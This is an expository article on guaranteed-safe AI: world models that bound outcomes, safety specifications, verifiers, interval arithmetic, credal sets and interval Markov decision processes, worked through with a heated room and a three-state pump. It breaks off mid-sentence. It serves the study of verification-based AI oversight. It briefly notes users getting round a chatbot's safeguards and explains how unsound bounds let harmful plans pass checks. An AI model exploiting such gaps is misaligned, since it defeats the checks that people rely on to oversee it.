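# Conservative world models: bounding outcomes instead of predicting them

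## What it means to bound outcomes rather than predict them

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals under which an AI system may act only when a mathematical argument shows that the action is safe enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. It argues that testing can reveal dangerous behaviour in an AI system but can't rule it out. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Good results also depend on the conditions of the test. A million miles of driving without a human taking over suggests a failure rate below about one per million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. They may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them.

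The alternative has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the world may respond to the AI system's actions. A *safety specification* formally states which outcomes are acceptable, often as an upper limit on the probability of harm. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In one of the paper's examples, a machine makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification rules out sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen. The machine makes a sequence only if the verifier confirms that its risk is below a conservative limit.

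Of the three parts, only the world model has to match reality. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area and describes the strictest kind, built up from physical laws, as still "challenging to construct". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, has run a programme on the idea since 2024. The programme's director, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that an international agreement to let powerful AI act only through such "gatekeepers" now looks less likely than it did. The programme has put more of its money into tools for formal modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application.

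Under the third condition of Definition 3.1 in the 2024 paper, which defines guaranteed-safe AI, the world model should include all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, "if feasible", these should be "conservatively overapproximated". An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly others that it cannot. Dalrymple and colleagues add in a footnote that the model's predictions need not be precise. This is a response to the objection that nobody can predict the world well enough to prove things about it. Because of the words "if feasible", a system can meet the definition without an over-approximation, but it then loses the simple argument, set out below, that what is proved about the model also holds in the world.

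### Three models of one room

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains the idea with a temperature. Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a room where some equipment fails at 60 degrees. A point forecast gives one number, such as 21 degrees at noon tomorrow. A probability distribution gives the chance of any range of temperatures, such as between 20 and 22 degrees or above 60. If the distribution is, for example, a bell curve centred on 21 with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the chance of passing 60 is less than one in 10^80. That number comes from the shape of the bell curve, not from any information about what heaters do when they break.

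The third model is the claim that the room's temperature stays below 50 degrees. It doesn't indicate which temperatures below 50 are more likely than others. It is true whether the room is at 12 degrees or 45.

Suppose the room can reach at most 38 degrees. The claim "below 50" is then *sound*, meaning it excludes nothing that can happen. "Below 35" is unsound, even if it would hold on all but a few days a year. A bound is *tight* when it allows little beyond what can happen and *loose* when it allows much more, so "below 39" is tight and "below 500" is loose. A bound that excludes nothing is *vacuous*. The standard example is "the probability lies between 0 and 1", which is true of every event.

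A bound is either sound or unsound, but sound bounds vary in tightness, and the specification determines how tight a bound must be. If equipment fails at 60, the bounds "below 50" and "below 39" are equally useful because both rule out failure. The bound "below 70" is also sound, but it is too loose to rule out failure.

Engineers who verify physical machines make the same distinction between predicting and bounding. Standard methods fit a model by minimizing its average error. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) points out that such a model describes the machine well on average but puts no limit on how far the machine may deviate from it. A safety proof needs that limit. The term "world model" can mislead here, because in machine learning it usually means an internal representation that an AI system learns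 to predict and plan with. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) observes that such models often don't include bounds on uncertainty and operating assumptions. A model that predicts well may therefore be useless as a premise in a safety proof.

### Uncertainty with and without probabilities

A model can leave something open by using a range, such as a range of temperatures, or by using *nondeterminism*, which means listing several possible behaviours without giving them probabilities. The proof must then hold for each behaviour. For example, somebody in the room may open a window, turn the dial to its maximum, or do nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for modelling people in particular. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would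 amount to a general artificial intelligence. Listing the things a person might do is much easier, although somebody still has to check that the list is complete.

A *credal set* is a middle course between a full list of outcomes without odds and a single probability distribution. It is a set of distributions, all treated as possible, and is the usual way to represent *Knightian uncertainty*, which differs from *Bayesian uncertainty* in that no single probability is assigned. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates Knightian uncertainty with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing green could be anything from zero to two thirds, and nothing about the urn favours one value over another. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents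 Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits the groundwork for credal sets to books by Isaac Levi (1980) and Peter Walley (1991).

If all we know about a coin is that its chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the credal set contains one distribution for every chance in that range. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. These are 0.4 and 0.7 for heads, and 0.3 and 0.6 for tails. A Bayesian would also put a prior over the range, and a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.55.

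The difference can change whether the coin meets a safety specification. Suppose heads stands for harm and the specification caps the probability of harm at 0.6. The coin passes on the Bayesian's figure of 0.55 but fails on the credal set, because the proof has to hold for every distribution in the set, including the one that gives harm a probability of 0.7.

The range of chances for a single toss is not always enough to determine the bounds on an outcome. If the coin is tossed twice and both tosses share the same unknown chance of heads, the probability of exactly one head lies between 0.42 and 0.50. If each toss can have a different chance within the range, the upper bound rises to 0.54. The modeller has to decide which case applies. For this reason, every unknown chance has a name in Liell-Cock and Staton's programming language, and choices under the same name must share one chance.

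The formal version of the 2024 definition describes a world model as a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI system observes. A model that returns only one distribution is a special case. Sets of distributions also appear in models with many steps, such as interval Markov decision processes, where each transition probability is known only to lie in a range. The British programme still aims to represent both kinds of uncertainty in one mathematical framework.

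### How a proof about a model carries over to the world

The case for over-approximation rests on a short argument:

1. Everything the real system can do is among the behaviours that the model allows.
2. A proof shows that no behaviour the model allows breaks the specification.
3. Therefore nothing the real system can do breaks the specification.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) use the argument in terms of sets in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. R is the set of outputs that the real machine can reach at a given moment, M is the set that the model can reach, and U is the set of unsafe outputs. If M contains all of R (R ⊆ M) and no unsafe outputs (M ∩ U = ∅), then the real machine cannot reach an unsafe output (R ∩ U = ∅). The check is repeated for every time step. The same reasoning applies to probabilities.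 If the true distribution belongs to the credal set, and the upper probability of harm (the highest that any distribution in the set gives) is at most 1%, then the true probability of harm is at most 1%.

The model must allow every behaviour the real system can produce if the argument is to work for every safety property. It need not resemble the system in any other way, and it may allow thousands of behaviours that never occur. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) states that this containment is both necessary and sufficient for safety properties to transfer. It is necessary because, if the real system can do something the model excludes, a specification forbidding exactly that behaviour can be proved for the model even though the real system can violate it.

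A verifier can check step 2 because it is mathematics. Step 1 is a claim about the world, and no proof inside the model can establish it, because such proofs cover only the behaviours the model allows, not the real system. Engineers can gather evidence for it by recording what a machine does and confirming that each recording falls within the model's range. But the number of recordings is finite, so Lützow and Althoff accept that containment can "not be proven in general".

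One response is to derive the model from something more trustworthy. The 2024 paper describes world models that come with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics. An *abstraction* is a simpler model whose states each stand for many states of a more detailed system. Such a proof would be a large achievement, but step 1 would remain as a claim about the physics and the initial facts that go into it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede the point about initial facts, giving the example that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on what human cells are like, which nobody can deduce from physical law alone.

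They also suggest including doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that is provably safe in the model should be safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound is about 0.90 over 100 steps and 0.37 over 1,000. The guarantee weakens quickly, and the value of ε is another claim about the world that needs its own justification. A monitor that compares observations with the model while the system runs can reveal that step 1 of the argument is false, but the absence of an alarm does not establish that it is true.

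### Two ways for a bound to fail

An unsound bound, which excludes outcomes that can happen, can let a harmful plan pass verification. Suppose the model of the room keeps the temperature below 50, but a stuck valve can raise it to 65. The verifier approves the heating plan with a correct proof, and the equipment still fails. Such omissions can be quite ordinary. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes a model that assumes sensors have no measurement noise. Engineers may verify the model successfully, but a monitor on a real system would find it violated almost all the time.

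A loose bound blocks useful action. If the model allows temperatures up to 70, no heating plan passes, even though many would be harmless. Ammann's reply to critics gives a higher-stakes example. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could compare every protein it codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus is safe in that respect, and this can be shown without simulating a human body. But Ammann grants that the same test would rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that a screen based on binding alone would reject many useful drugs.

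Fixing either failure tends to cause the other. Widening a bound makes it more likely to be sound but less likely to permit a proof. It can also make the proof harder to find because, as *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* notes, a model that covers more behaviours has more parameters and a larger scope. Narrowing the bound has the opposite effects. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff therefore aim for sets that are large enough to cover everything the system does but otherwise as small as possible.

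An unsound bound is harder to notice than a loose one. A bound that is too loose makes the proof fail, so the engineer knows immediately. With an unsound bound, the proof may succeed, and nothing looks wrong until the system does something the model excluded. Data sometimes exposes the error earlier. In one older method, the engineer assumes a limit on measurement noise and then computes which parameter values fit the recordings. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues mention that if the limit is too tight, there may be no such values, which is a clear warning.

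### The dispute over judgement

In the programme thesis, Ammann expects AI systems to take over much of the work of finding and checking proofs. As they do, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to understand and audit. The bounds in a world model are among those assumptions. Setting them may take less scientific judgement than making a prediction, or just as much judgement may be needed to choose bounds that are true and still tight enough to use.

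Ammann holds that a sound bound needs less knowledge than a prediction, because a claim can be accurate without being exact. The critics Andrew Dickson and Tom Dietterich give reasons to think that bounding just moves the need for judgement elsewhere, since a proof covers only a simplified picture of the world and, in Dietterich's view, safety in an open world would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty. A third view is that measurements can set the bounds, perhaps with AI systems doing part of the modelling. The work of Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff supports this view for physical machines. A fourth approach is to infer from data how probable each world model is and weight it accordingly, instead of preparing for the worst one. This is close to a proposal of Bengio's that Dalrymple and colleagues include in their framework.

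## How bounds are computed: sets, intervals and families of probabilities

To calculate with bounds, a program replaces each uncertain number with a range and each uncertain probability distribution with a set of distributions. It then uses fixed rules to carry these ranges and sets from one moment to the next. If the inputs are sound and the program applies the rules correctly, the result is also sound, but it can be very loose even when the inputs are tight. A verifier may therefore reject a harmless plan because people know too little about the world to set narrow ranges, or because the calculation discarded something they knew. More science can help narrow the initial ranges, but it won't stop the calculation from discarding information.

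### Ranges and reachable sets

*Interval arithmetic* computes limits on the values a calculation can give. To add two ranges, the program adds the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together, so [1, 2] + [5, 7] = [6, 9]. Subtraction pairs opposite ends, so [5, 7] − [1, 2] = [3, 6]. To multiply, the program computes all four products of the ends and keeps the smallest and the largest. It also rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, because ordinary rounding could exclude a possible value.

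Take the heated room again. Suppose its temperature follows a simple rule each hour:

next temperature = 0.9 × present temperature + 0.1 × outdoor temperature + heating

The room is now between 18 and 22 degrees, the outdoor temperature stays between −5 and 10, and the heater adds between 0 and 2.8 degrees an hour. The lowest possible temperature an hour from now is 0.9 × 18 − 0.5 = 15.7, and the highest is 0.9 × 22 + 1 + 2.8 = 23.6. The range [15.7, 23.6] is the *reachable set* after one hour, the set of all states the system can be in at that time. Applying the rule to this range gives about [13.6, 25.0] after two hours.

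The upper end keeps rising, but it never passes 38. If the room is at 38 degrees or below, an hour later it is at most 0.9 × 38 + 1 + 2.8 = 38. A set that the system cannot leave is *invariant*, and finding one replaces an endless calculation with a single check. Here the check proves that equipment that fails at 60 degrees is safe for any number of hours, as long as the rule and the ranges for the weather and the heater are right.

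In this example the intervals are as tight as possible, because each uncertain quantity appears once and a warmer room now always means a warmer room later. Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, which studies neural networks that read texts of any length. If every part of a system's state feeds into the next state with a coefficient of zero or more, and the coefficients and disturbances vary independently within their ranges, repeating the step adds no looseness.

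### How a calculation loosens a bound

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1. Then x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The subtraction rule treats the two ranges as unrelated because nothing in them records that they describe the same number. This *dependency problem* can arise whenever an uncertain quantity enters a calculation more than once. For example, if up to one unit of heat flows from one room into the next, the total heat in the two rooms stays the same. But if a program subtracts [0, 1] from the first room's heat and adds [0, 1] to the second's, its bounds will allow the total to have risen or fallen by up to one unit.

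Rewriting the calculation sometimes fixes this. For x between −1 and 1, the expression x² + x takes values from −0.25 to 2, but working term by term gives a range of −1 to 2. Writing it as (x + ½)² − ¼ makes x appear only once, so the rules give the exact range.

The shape of the sets can also make the bounds loose. With two uncertain quantities, a pair of ranges describes an upright rectangle, or *box*. Suppose the possible states form an upright square, and the system rotates this square by 45 degrees at each step. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest box around it is √2 (about 1.41) times as wide as the original square. The program keeps only this box, so at the next step it rotates the box and draws a larger one around it. The box is twice as wide as the original square after two steps and 32 times as wide after ten, although the true square has not grown.

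This is the *wrapping effect*, which the mathematician Ramon Moore described in *Interval Analysis* (1966), the book that established the field. Rotation is still the standard example. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) turns a square 0.1 wide by 45 degrees eight times. This full revolution returns the square to where it began, but replacing it with its bounding box after each turn leaves a box 1.6 wide.

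Boxes can grow even while the true set of states stays small. Xie and Alanwar scale Moore's example so that each step turns the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to about 85% of its size, and then adds a disturbance of strength at most ε. The true state stays within about 4.7ε of its starting point, but the box grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step and extends to about 93ε after 20 steps. If the specification forbids either coordinate from going beyond 10ε, the real system always meets it, but a proof that uses boxes fails at the ninth step.

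The cause is again a lost cancellation. Before the disturbance is added, the new value of the first coordinate is 0.6(x + y) and that of the second is 0.6(y − x). The minus sign makes the two coordinates' influences partly cancel over successive steps. But adding or subtracting a range widens the result by the same amount, so the widths grow as if the minus sign were a plus. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives the general condition for such systems. If A is the matrix of coefficients, the true state settles down when every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in size. The interval calculation diverges if the matrix with all its minus signs removed has an eigenvalue larger than 1.

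Engineers can choose a shape that suits the motion. A disk turned by 45 degrees is the same disk, and in Xie and Alanwar's example disks stay within the 4.7ε limit forever. Engineers can also cover the true set with many small boxes instead of one large one, although *Covers for Initial Value Problem* finds that the rotating square then needs more and more boxes as time passes. Both methods tighten the bound without any new facts about the system, but they require mathematical skill and computing time.

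### What makes an abstraction sound

Moore's methods compute with ranges of numbers. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced *abstract interpretation*, a general theory for analysing computer programs in a similar way. An analyser runs the program on descriptions of its variables, such as "between 0 and 10" or "positive", instead of on particular values. World models can use such descriptions too. An abstract model of a cooling pump might have just three states, Normal, Strained and Failed, where Normal stands for every combination of temperature, pressure and wear within the maker's limits.

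Such an abstraction is sound if every step the real system can take has a counterpart in the model. If some pump in Normal condition can become Strained within a day, the model must allow the step from Normal to Strained. It may also allow steps that no pump ever takes.

Dalrymple and colleagues put the condition into symbols in a footnote:

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Here f is the real system's dynamics, a links each detailed state to the abstract states that describe it, and g is the model's dynamics. Each side reads from left to right. The left side takes a step of the real system and then uses a to describe the result. The right side uses a to describe the starting state and then takes a step of the model. The symbol ⪯ means that the right side must allow everything the left side can produce.

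*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives a version with explicit probabilities in Definition 3. The detailed states are divided into regions, and each region s becomes one state of the model. For each region s and action a, the model has a set Γ(s, a) of probability distributions over the next region, called a credal set. The model is sound if, for every detailed state x in s and every action a, the true distribution over the next region belongs to Γ(s, a).

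The credal set must cover every detailed state x in s. For example, a worn pump and a new one may both count as Normal but have different chances of failing. Even if an engineer knows both chances exactly, the model doesn't record whether the pump is worn, so its credal set has to contain both distributions. Some of the Knightian uncertainty in a world model therefore comes from deliberately leaving out detail to keep the model small, and it would remain even if the science were complete.

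The definition is also conservative at the edge of the safe area. Any region that contains even one unsafe state counts as wholly unsafe, and in the model, a system that enters an unsafe region stays there. Once every step meets the definition, the guarantee extends to whole runs. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the true probability of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states lies between the lower and upper probabilities calculated from the model. Their "true" system is a set of equations with a known noise distribution, so the proof doesn't cover any differences between those equations and a physical machine.

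### Interval Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action taken. An interval MDP replaces each of these probabilities with a range. The credal set for a state and an action contains every distribution whose probabilities all fall within these ranges. Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean studied such models in 2000 under the name bounded-parameter MDPs. The ranges can come from physics, expert judgement or samples.

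The same format can represent plain nondeterminism. Each action a person in the room might take gets the probability range [0, 1], so the credal set contains every probability distribution over those actions, including those that give one action probability 1.

It helps to picture the search for the worst case as a game. The planner chooses an action, and then an *adversary*, also called nature, picks the distribution in the credal set that makes harm most likely. The adversary is a device for finding that distribution and doesn't imply that the world is hostile.

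*Robust value iteration* solves the game backwards from the end. Let U₀ be 1 for states that count as failure and 0 for all others. The upper probability of failure within k + 1 steps then follows from the upper probabilities for k steps:

Uₖ₊₁(s) = min over actions a of [ max over P in Γ(s, a) of Σ P(s′) Uₖ(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Replacing the adversary's "max" with "min", while keeping the planner's actions fixed, gives the lower probability.

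With intervals, the adversary's best move is easy to find. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes the procedure. The adversary first gives every next state its minimum probability. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, so the adversary gives as much of the remainder as it can to the state from which failure is most likely. Once that state reaches its maximum, the adversary moves on to the state with the next highest chance of failure, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

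### A pump with three states

Suppose the cooling pump runs under one fixed action, such as normal operation, and that each step lasts a day. These are the ranges for the next day's state:

| Today | Normal tomorrow | Strained tomorrow | Failed tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.84 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Strained | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

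Suilen and colleagues' definition requires the probability range for every possible transition to start above zero. This condition simplifies problems with no time limit, but a calculation over a fixed number of days does not need it.

With one day left, only immediate failure matters. From Normal, the adversary gives Failed its maximum probability of 0.01, and how it divides the other 0.99 between Normal and Strained makes no difference. From Strained, it gives Failed 0.10. These are the upper probabilities of failure within a day.

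With two days to go, the division does matter, because a pump that is Strained tomorrow may fail the day after. From Normal, the three minimums are 0.84, 0.05 and 0, which leaves 0.11 to hand out. Failed comes first and takes 0.01, which is all it may have. Strained comes next and takes the remaining 0.10, which brings it to its maximum of 0.15. Normal stays at 0.84. The upper probability of failure within two days is

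0.84 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0334

From Strained, the minimums are 0.60, 0 and 0.02, which leaves 0.38 of the probability to assign. The adversary adds 0.08 to Failed and 0.30 to Strained, so the distribution is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The two-day figure from Strained is 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.136.

With three days to go, the order of danger is still Failed, Strained, Normal, so the adversary chooses the same distributions. From Normal the result is

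0.84 × 0.0334 + 0.15 × 0.136 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0585

The lower probability of failure comes from assigning the spare probability in the opposite order, starting with Normal. From Normal, all 0.11 goes to staying Normal, which gives probabilities of 0.95 for Normal, 0.05 for Strained and 0 for Failed. From Strained, Normal rises to its maximum of 0.90, Failed stays at 0.02 and Strained gets the remaining 0.08. Within one day the lower probability of failure is 0 from Normal and 0.02 from Strained. Within two days it is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 from Normal and 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.0216 from Strained. Within three days it is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.0216, or about 0.0020, from Normal.

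| Days | Lower probability of failure, starting from Normal | Upper probability of failure, starting from Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0334 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0585 |

If the specification allows at most a 10% chance of failure within three days, the pump passes, because even the worst distributions give less than 6%. The list of upper probabilities can serve as the proof, because a verifier can check it without trusting the program that produced it. The verifier repeats the adversary's short calculation for each state and day and confirms that no figure is too low.

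If the specification allows at most a 1% chance of failure within three days, the pump fails the check, but its true chance may still be below 1%. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.94, 0.06 and 0 from Normal, and 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03 from Strained. These all lie within the ranges and give a chance of about 0.4%. The same ranges also fit a pump with a 5.85% chance, so the model gives both pumps the same bounds.

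The calculation also helps show which range to narrow. Reducing the upper end of the range for the direct step from Normal to Failed tenfold, to 0.001, lowers the three-day upper probability only to about 3.5%. Most of the remaining probability comes from pumps that first become Strained. The gap between the upper and lower probabilities widens over longer periods. With the original ranges, the upper probability is about 8.3% within four days and 10.7% within five, so the 10% limit no longer holds on the fifth day. The lower probability within five days is only about 0.4%.

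Questions with no time limit need more care, because a program can stop calculating too early. In this model the pump is certain to fail eventually, even with the most favourable distributions. But the lower figure rises by only about 0.001 a day at first, so a program that stopped as soon as the figure changed by less than 0.002 would report almost no risk. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that two established tools for interval models use stopping rules that don't guarantee an answer close to the true value. Stopping too early can make an upper bound on harm too low, even when the model's ranges are sound. For a wide class of models, their own method reports at any moment how far off its answer could be, and their prototype can solve models with a million states in under a minute.

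### Distributions that the system cannot produce

The pump's ranges were given, but engineers who know a system's equations can calculate such ranges from reachable sets. Gracia and Lahijanian divide the possible noise into cells, each with a known probability. For each region, action and noise cell, they calculate the reachable set, which is the set of states the system can reach. The lower end of the range for a target region is the total probability of the noise cells whose reachable sets lie entirely inside the target. The upper end is the total probability of the cells whose reachable sets touch it.

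Their first example has six regions in a row and five noise cells, each with probability 1/5. From region 1, the first noise cell leads somewhere in region 1 or 2, the second somewhere in region 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads somewhere in region 5 or 6. No reachable set lies inside a single region, so the lower bound on the probability of reaching each region is 0. One reachable set overlaps region 1 and one overlaps region 6, so the upper bound for each of them is 1/5. Two reachable sets overlap each of the four regions in between, so the upper bound for each of those is 2/5.

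These ranges are sound, but they admit distributions the system can't produce. One such distribution assigns 1/5 to region 1, 2/5 to region 2, 2/5 to region 3 and nothing to the others. Every number is within its range and the total is 1. But the fifth noise cell occurs with probability 1/5 and always leads to region 5 or region 6, so the combined probability of those two regions must be at least 1/5. The separate ranges don't include this constraint, just as the range computed for x − x didn't reflect that both terms were the same number.

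The loss can affect whether a plan passes. Suppose regions 5 and 6 are the harmful ones. Only the fourth and fifth noise cells can lead there, so the true probability of harm is at most 2/5. The interval model allows 2/5 for region 5 and 1/5 for region 6, or 3/5 in total. If the specification capped the probability of harm at 1/2, the system would meet it, but nobody could prove that with the interval model.

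Gracia and Lahijanian's first remedy is to add probability ranges for groups of regions, called *clusters*. They call the result a multi-interval MDP. A lower limit of 1/5 on the combined probability of regions 5 and 6 removes the impossible distribution above. An older method uses clusters that don't overlap, such as regions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, but it still allows a distribution with 2/5 on region 2, 2/5 on region 3 and 1/5 on region 6. This distribution is impossible because the fourth noise cell must lead to region 4 or region 5. Overlapping clusters based on the reachable sets remove it too.

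Even ranges on both single regions and clusters can be too loose. If region 3 is split into two halves, only two noise cells lead to either half, so the halves can receive a total probability of at most 2/5, but the ranges still permit 3/5.

The second remedy is to keep the noise cells in the model. A *set-valued MDP* assigns each noise cell's exact probability to the cluster of regions that the cell's reachable set touches, and the adversary chooses only how to distribute it within that cluster. In the example, the adversary has five portions of 1/5 and can place each in one of two neighbouring regions or divide it between them. It can no longer create the impossible distributions, because every portion must go to regions its noise cell can reach. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same regions and noise cells, a set-valued model is always at least as tight as a multi-interval one,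 whatever clusters the engineer picks.

The set-valued model is also easier to solve. With overlapping clusters, the adversary's choice becomes a linear program, an optimization problem that takes noticeably longer than sorting a list. In a set-valued model, the adversary only searches each cluster for the region from which failure is most likely. On a model of a moving vehicle with 27,001 states and 65 noise cells, the multi-interval calculation exceeded a six-hour limit, while the set-valued one took about 14 minutes. The set-valued model also gave tighter bounds in the benchmarks.

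Refinement, or dividing the regions more finely, may not tighten a loose bound when the model uses intervals. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) prove in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that the lower and upper probabilities from an interval model can stay at 0 and 1 however small the regions become. This can happen when the system stretches regions, so that a region's reachable set is wider than the region. Smaller regions have smaller reachable sets, but these still straddle several of the smaller regions, so the lower ends of the intervals stay at 0.

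The set-valued bounds converge to the true best probability as the regions and noise cells shrink, provided the system is smooth enough. The negative result applies to intervals built from reachable sets as described above. For simpler systems, such as some with Gaussian noise added at each step, intervals calculated in other ways do converge.

The interval model that stays at 0 and 1 gives a vacuous bound even though the engineers know the equations and the noise exactly. A loose bound is therefore weak evidence of missing knowledge about the system. Before collecting more data or consulting more experts, it makes sense to check whether a different representation would give a usable bound from the same facts.

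### Independent and linked choices

The adversary in an interval MDP chooses separately for each state and action, so its choice at one state does not limit its choice at another. This property of the credal sets is called *rectangularity*, because two independent ranges form a rectangle. A link between the ranges would leave only part of the rectangle, such as a line.

The coin from the previous section, whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, shows what this costs. For exactly one head in two tosses, the upper probability was 0.50 with one shared chance and 0.54 with two separate chances fixed in advance. A rectangular model goes further. After the first toss, the system is in one of two different states, "heads so far" or "tails so far", and the adversary chooses separately for each. It sets the chance of heads to 0.4 for the first toss. If heads comes up, it keeps the chance at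 0.4 to make tails likely, and if tails comes up, it raises the chance to 0.7. The upper probability of exactly one head is then

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.66

No single coin has a probability above 0.50. The extra 0.16 comes entirely from dropping the link.

Independent choices make the calculation easy, because the adversary can find the worst distribution for each state separately, as it did for the pump. If the choices are linked, it has to consider all the states together, and the worst case may lie inside a range instead of at an end. For the coin with one shared chance between 0.4 and 0.7, the worst value is 0.5. Suilen and colleagues report a result by Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues on discounted long-run rewards, where later rewards count for less. For convex credal sets, meaning sets that contain every mixture of their members, the time needed to find a fixed plan's worst-case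 value grows only polynomially with the size of the model if the sets are rectangular. Without rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe it has no fast general solution. He and Parker (2026) choose intervals for the same reason in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, which extends these methods to several decision-makers acting at once.

Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, worked out the general theory of robust MDPs in papers published in 2005. They also asked whether the adversary must repeat its earlier choice when the system returns to a state, or may choose again. Iyengar showed that, in rectangular models, this doesn't affect the worst-case value if the planner and the adversary both follow rules that depend only on the present state. In the pump example, the adversary gained nothing by changing its choice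 from day to day. The bounds in such models are loose because the adversary's choices in different states aren't linked, and letting it choose again in the same state doesn't make them looser.

In real machines, the probabilities for different states are often linked. Suppose one alarm setting affects two of the pump's probabilities. With a sensitive alarm, the pump moves into Strained with probability 0.15, but the alarm catches faults early, so a Strained pump fails with probability only 0.02. With an insensitive alarm, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.10, and the settings in between lie on a straight line between the two pairs. The interval model lets the adversary combine 0.15 with 0.10, although no setting produces both. Restoring the link, with all other ranges unchanged, lowers the upper probability of failure within two days from 0.0334 to about 0.0252. The worst setting is roughly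 a third of the way from insensitive to sensitive.

Other families of distributions keep different kinds of information. An *L1 model* starts from an estimated distribution for each state and action and limits the total error across all outcomes. If the limit is 0.02, the adversary may move at most 0.01 of probability from the safer outcomes to the most dangerous one. This model is still rectangular and easy to solve. A *multi-environment MDP* lists several complete models, such as one for each alarm setting, and the adversary picks one at the start. This preserves every link between the probabilities for different states and actions, but the best plan may have to depend on what has happened so far and choose some actions at random.

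The bound also depends on whether the adversary sees the planner's action before choosing its own. In one example from Suilen and colleagues, the planner is guaranteed an expected reward of 75 if the adversary must choose without seeing the action, but only 55 if it sees the action first. Which order applies depends on the situation being modelled, and no algorithm can determine it.

When a modeller doesn't know whether two probabilities are linked, the cautious choice is to let them vary independently. The larger credal set still contains every linked combination, so the bound stays sound and at worst becomes looser. Adding a link is a further assumption. If the alarm doesn't work as the engineers suppose, the true distributions may lie outside the smaller set, and the tighter bound of 0.0252 may be false.

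## The case that a sound bound needs less knowledge than a prediction

The calculations above all start from ranges that somebody has to get right. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI argue that getting the ranges right takes much less knowledge than predicting what will happen inside them. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the fullest version of this argument. Ammann grants the critics' premise that a guarantee is about a model and that no model matches the world perfectly. But a model can leave out nearly everything and still be true. A safety proof needs a sound model, but the model doesn't have to be *complete*, which in formal methods means that every truth about the system follows from it. Ammann therefore sees the crux as "making sure the model preserves soundness", with precision mattering much less.

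Logic partly supports the claim that a sound bound needs less knowledge than a prediction. If a room will be at 21 degrees at noon, it will also be below 50, so the bound is at least as likely to be true as the forecast. Evidence can also support the bound without supporting any forecast. The heater's power and the local weather records may be enough to show that the room can't reach 50 degrees, but not whether it will be at 19 or 23.

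This comparison favours the bound because both claims are about the same moment. A forecaster can have a small average error while knowing nothing about the hottest hour in ten years, but a ten-year bound has to cover that hour. Bounding takes less knowledge of what usually happens than forecasting does, but it may take more knowledge of extremes.

### Rough starting conditions

Andrew Dickson objects that a proof about the physical world would need detailed and complete data on the world's initial conditions. Ammann agrees that a deterministic model would need such data, because it computes one future from one starting point. A model that allows for many futures can start from a range of starting points instead. For example, if the temperature of the heated room from the previous section is at most 38 degrees now, it stays at or below 38, so nobody has to measure the temperature in each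 corner.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the British programme builds this into the form of the guarantee. Let I be the set of all plausible starting conditions. The proof should show that

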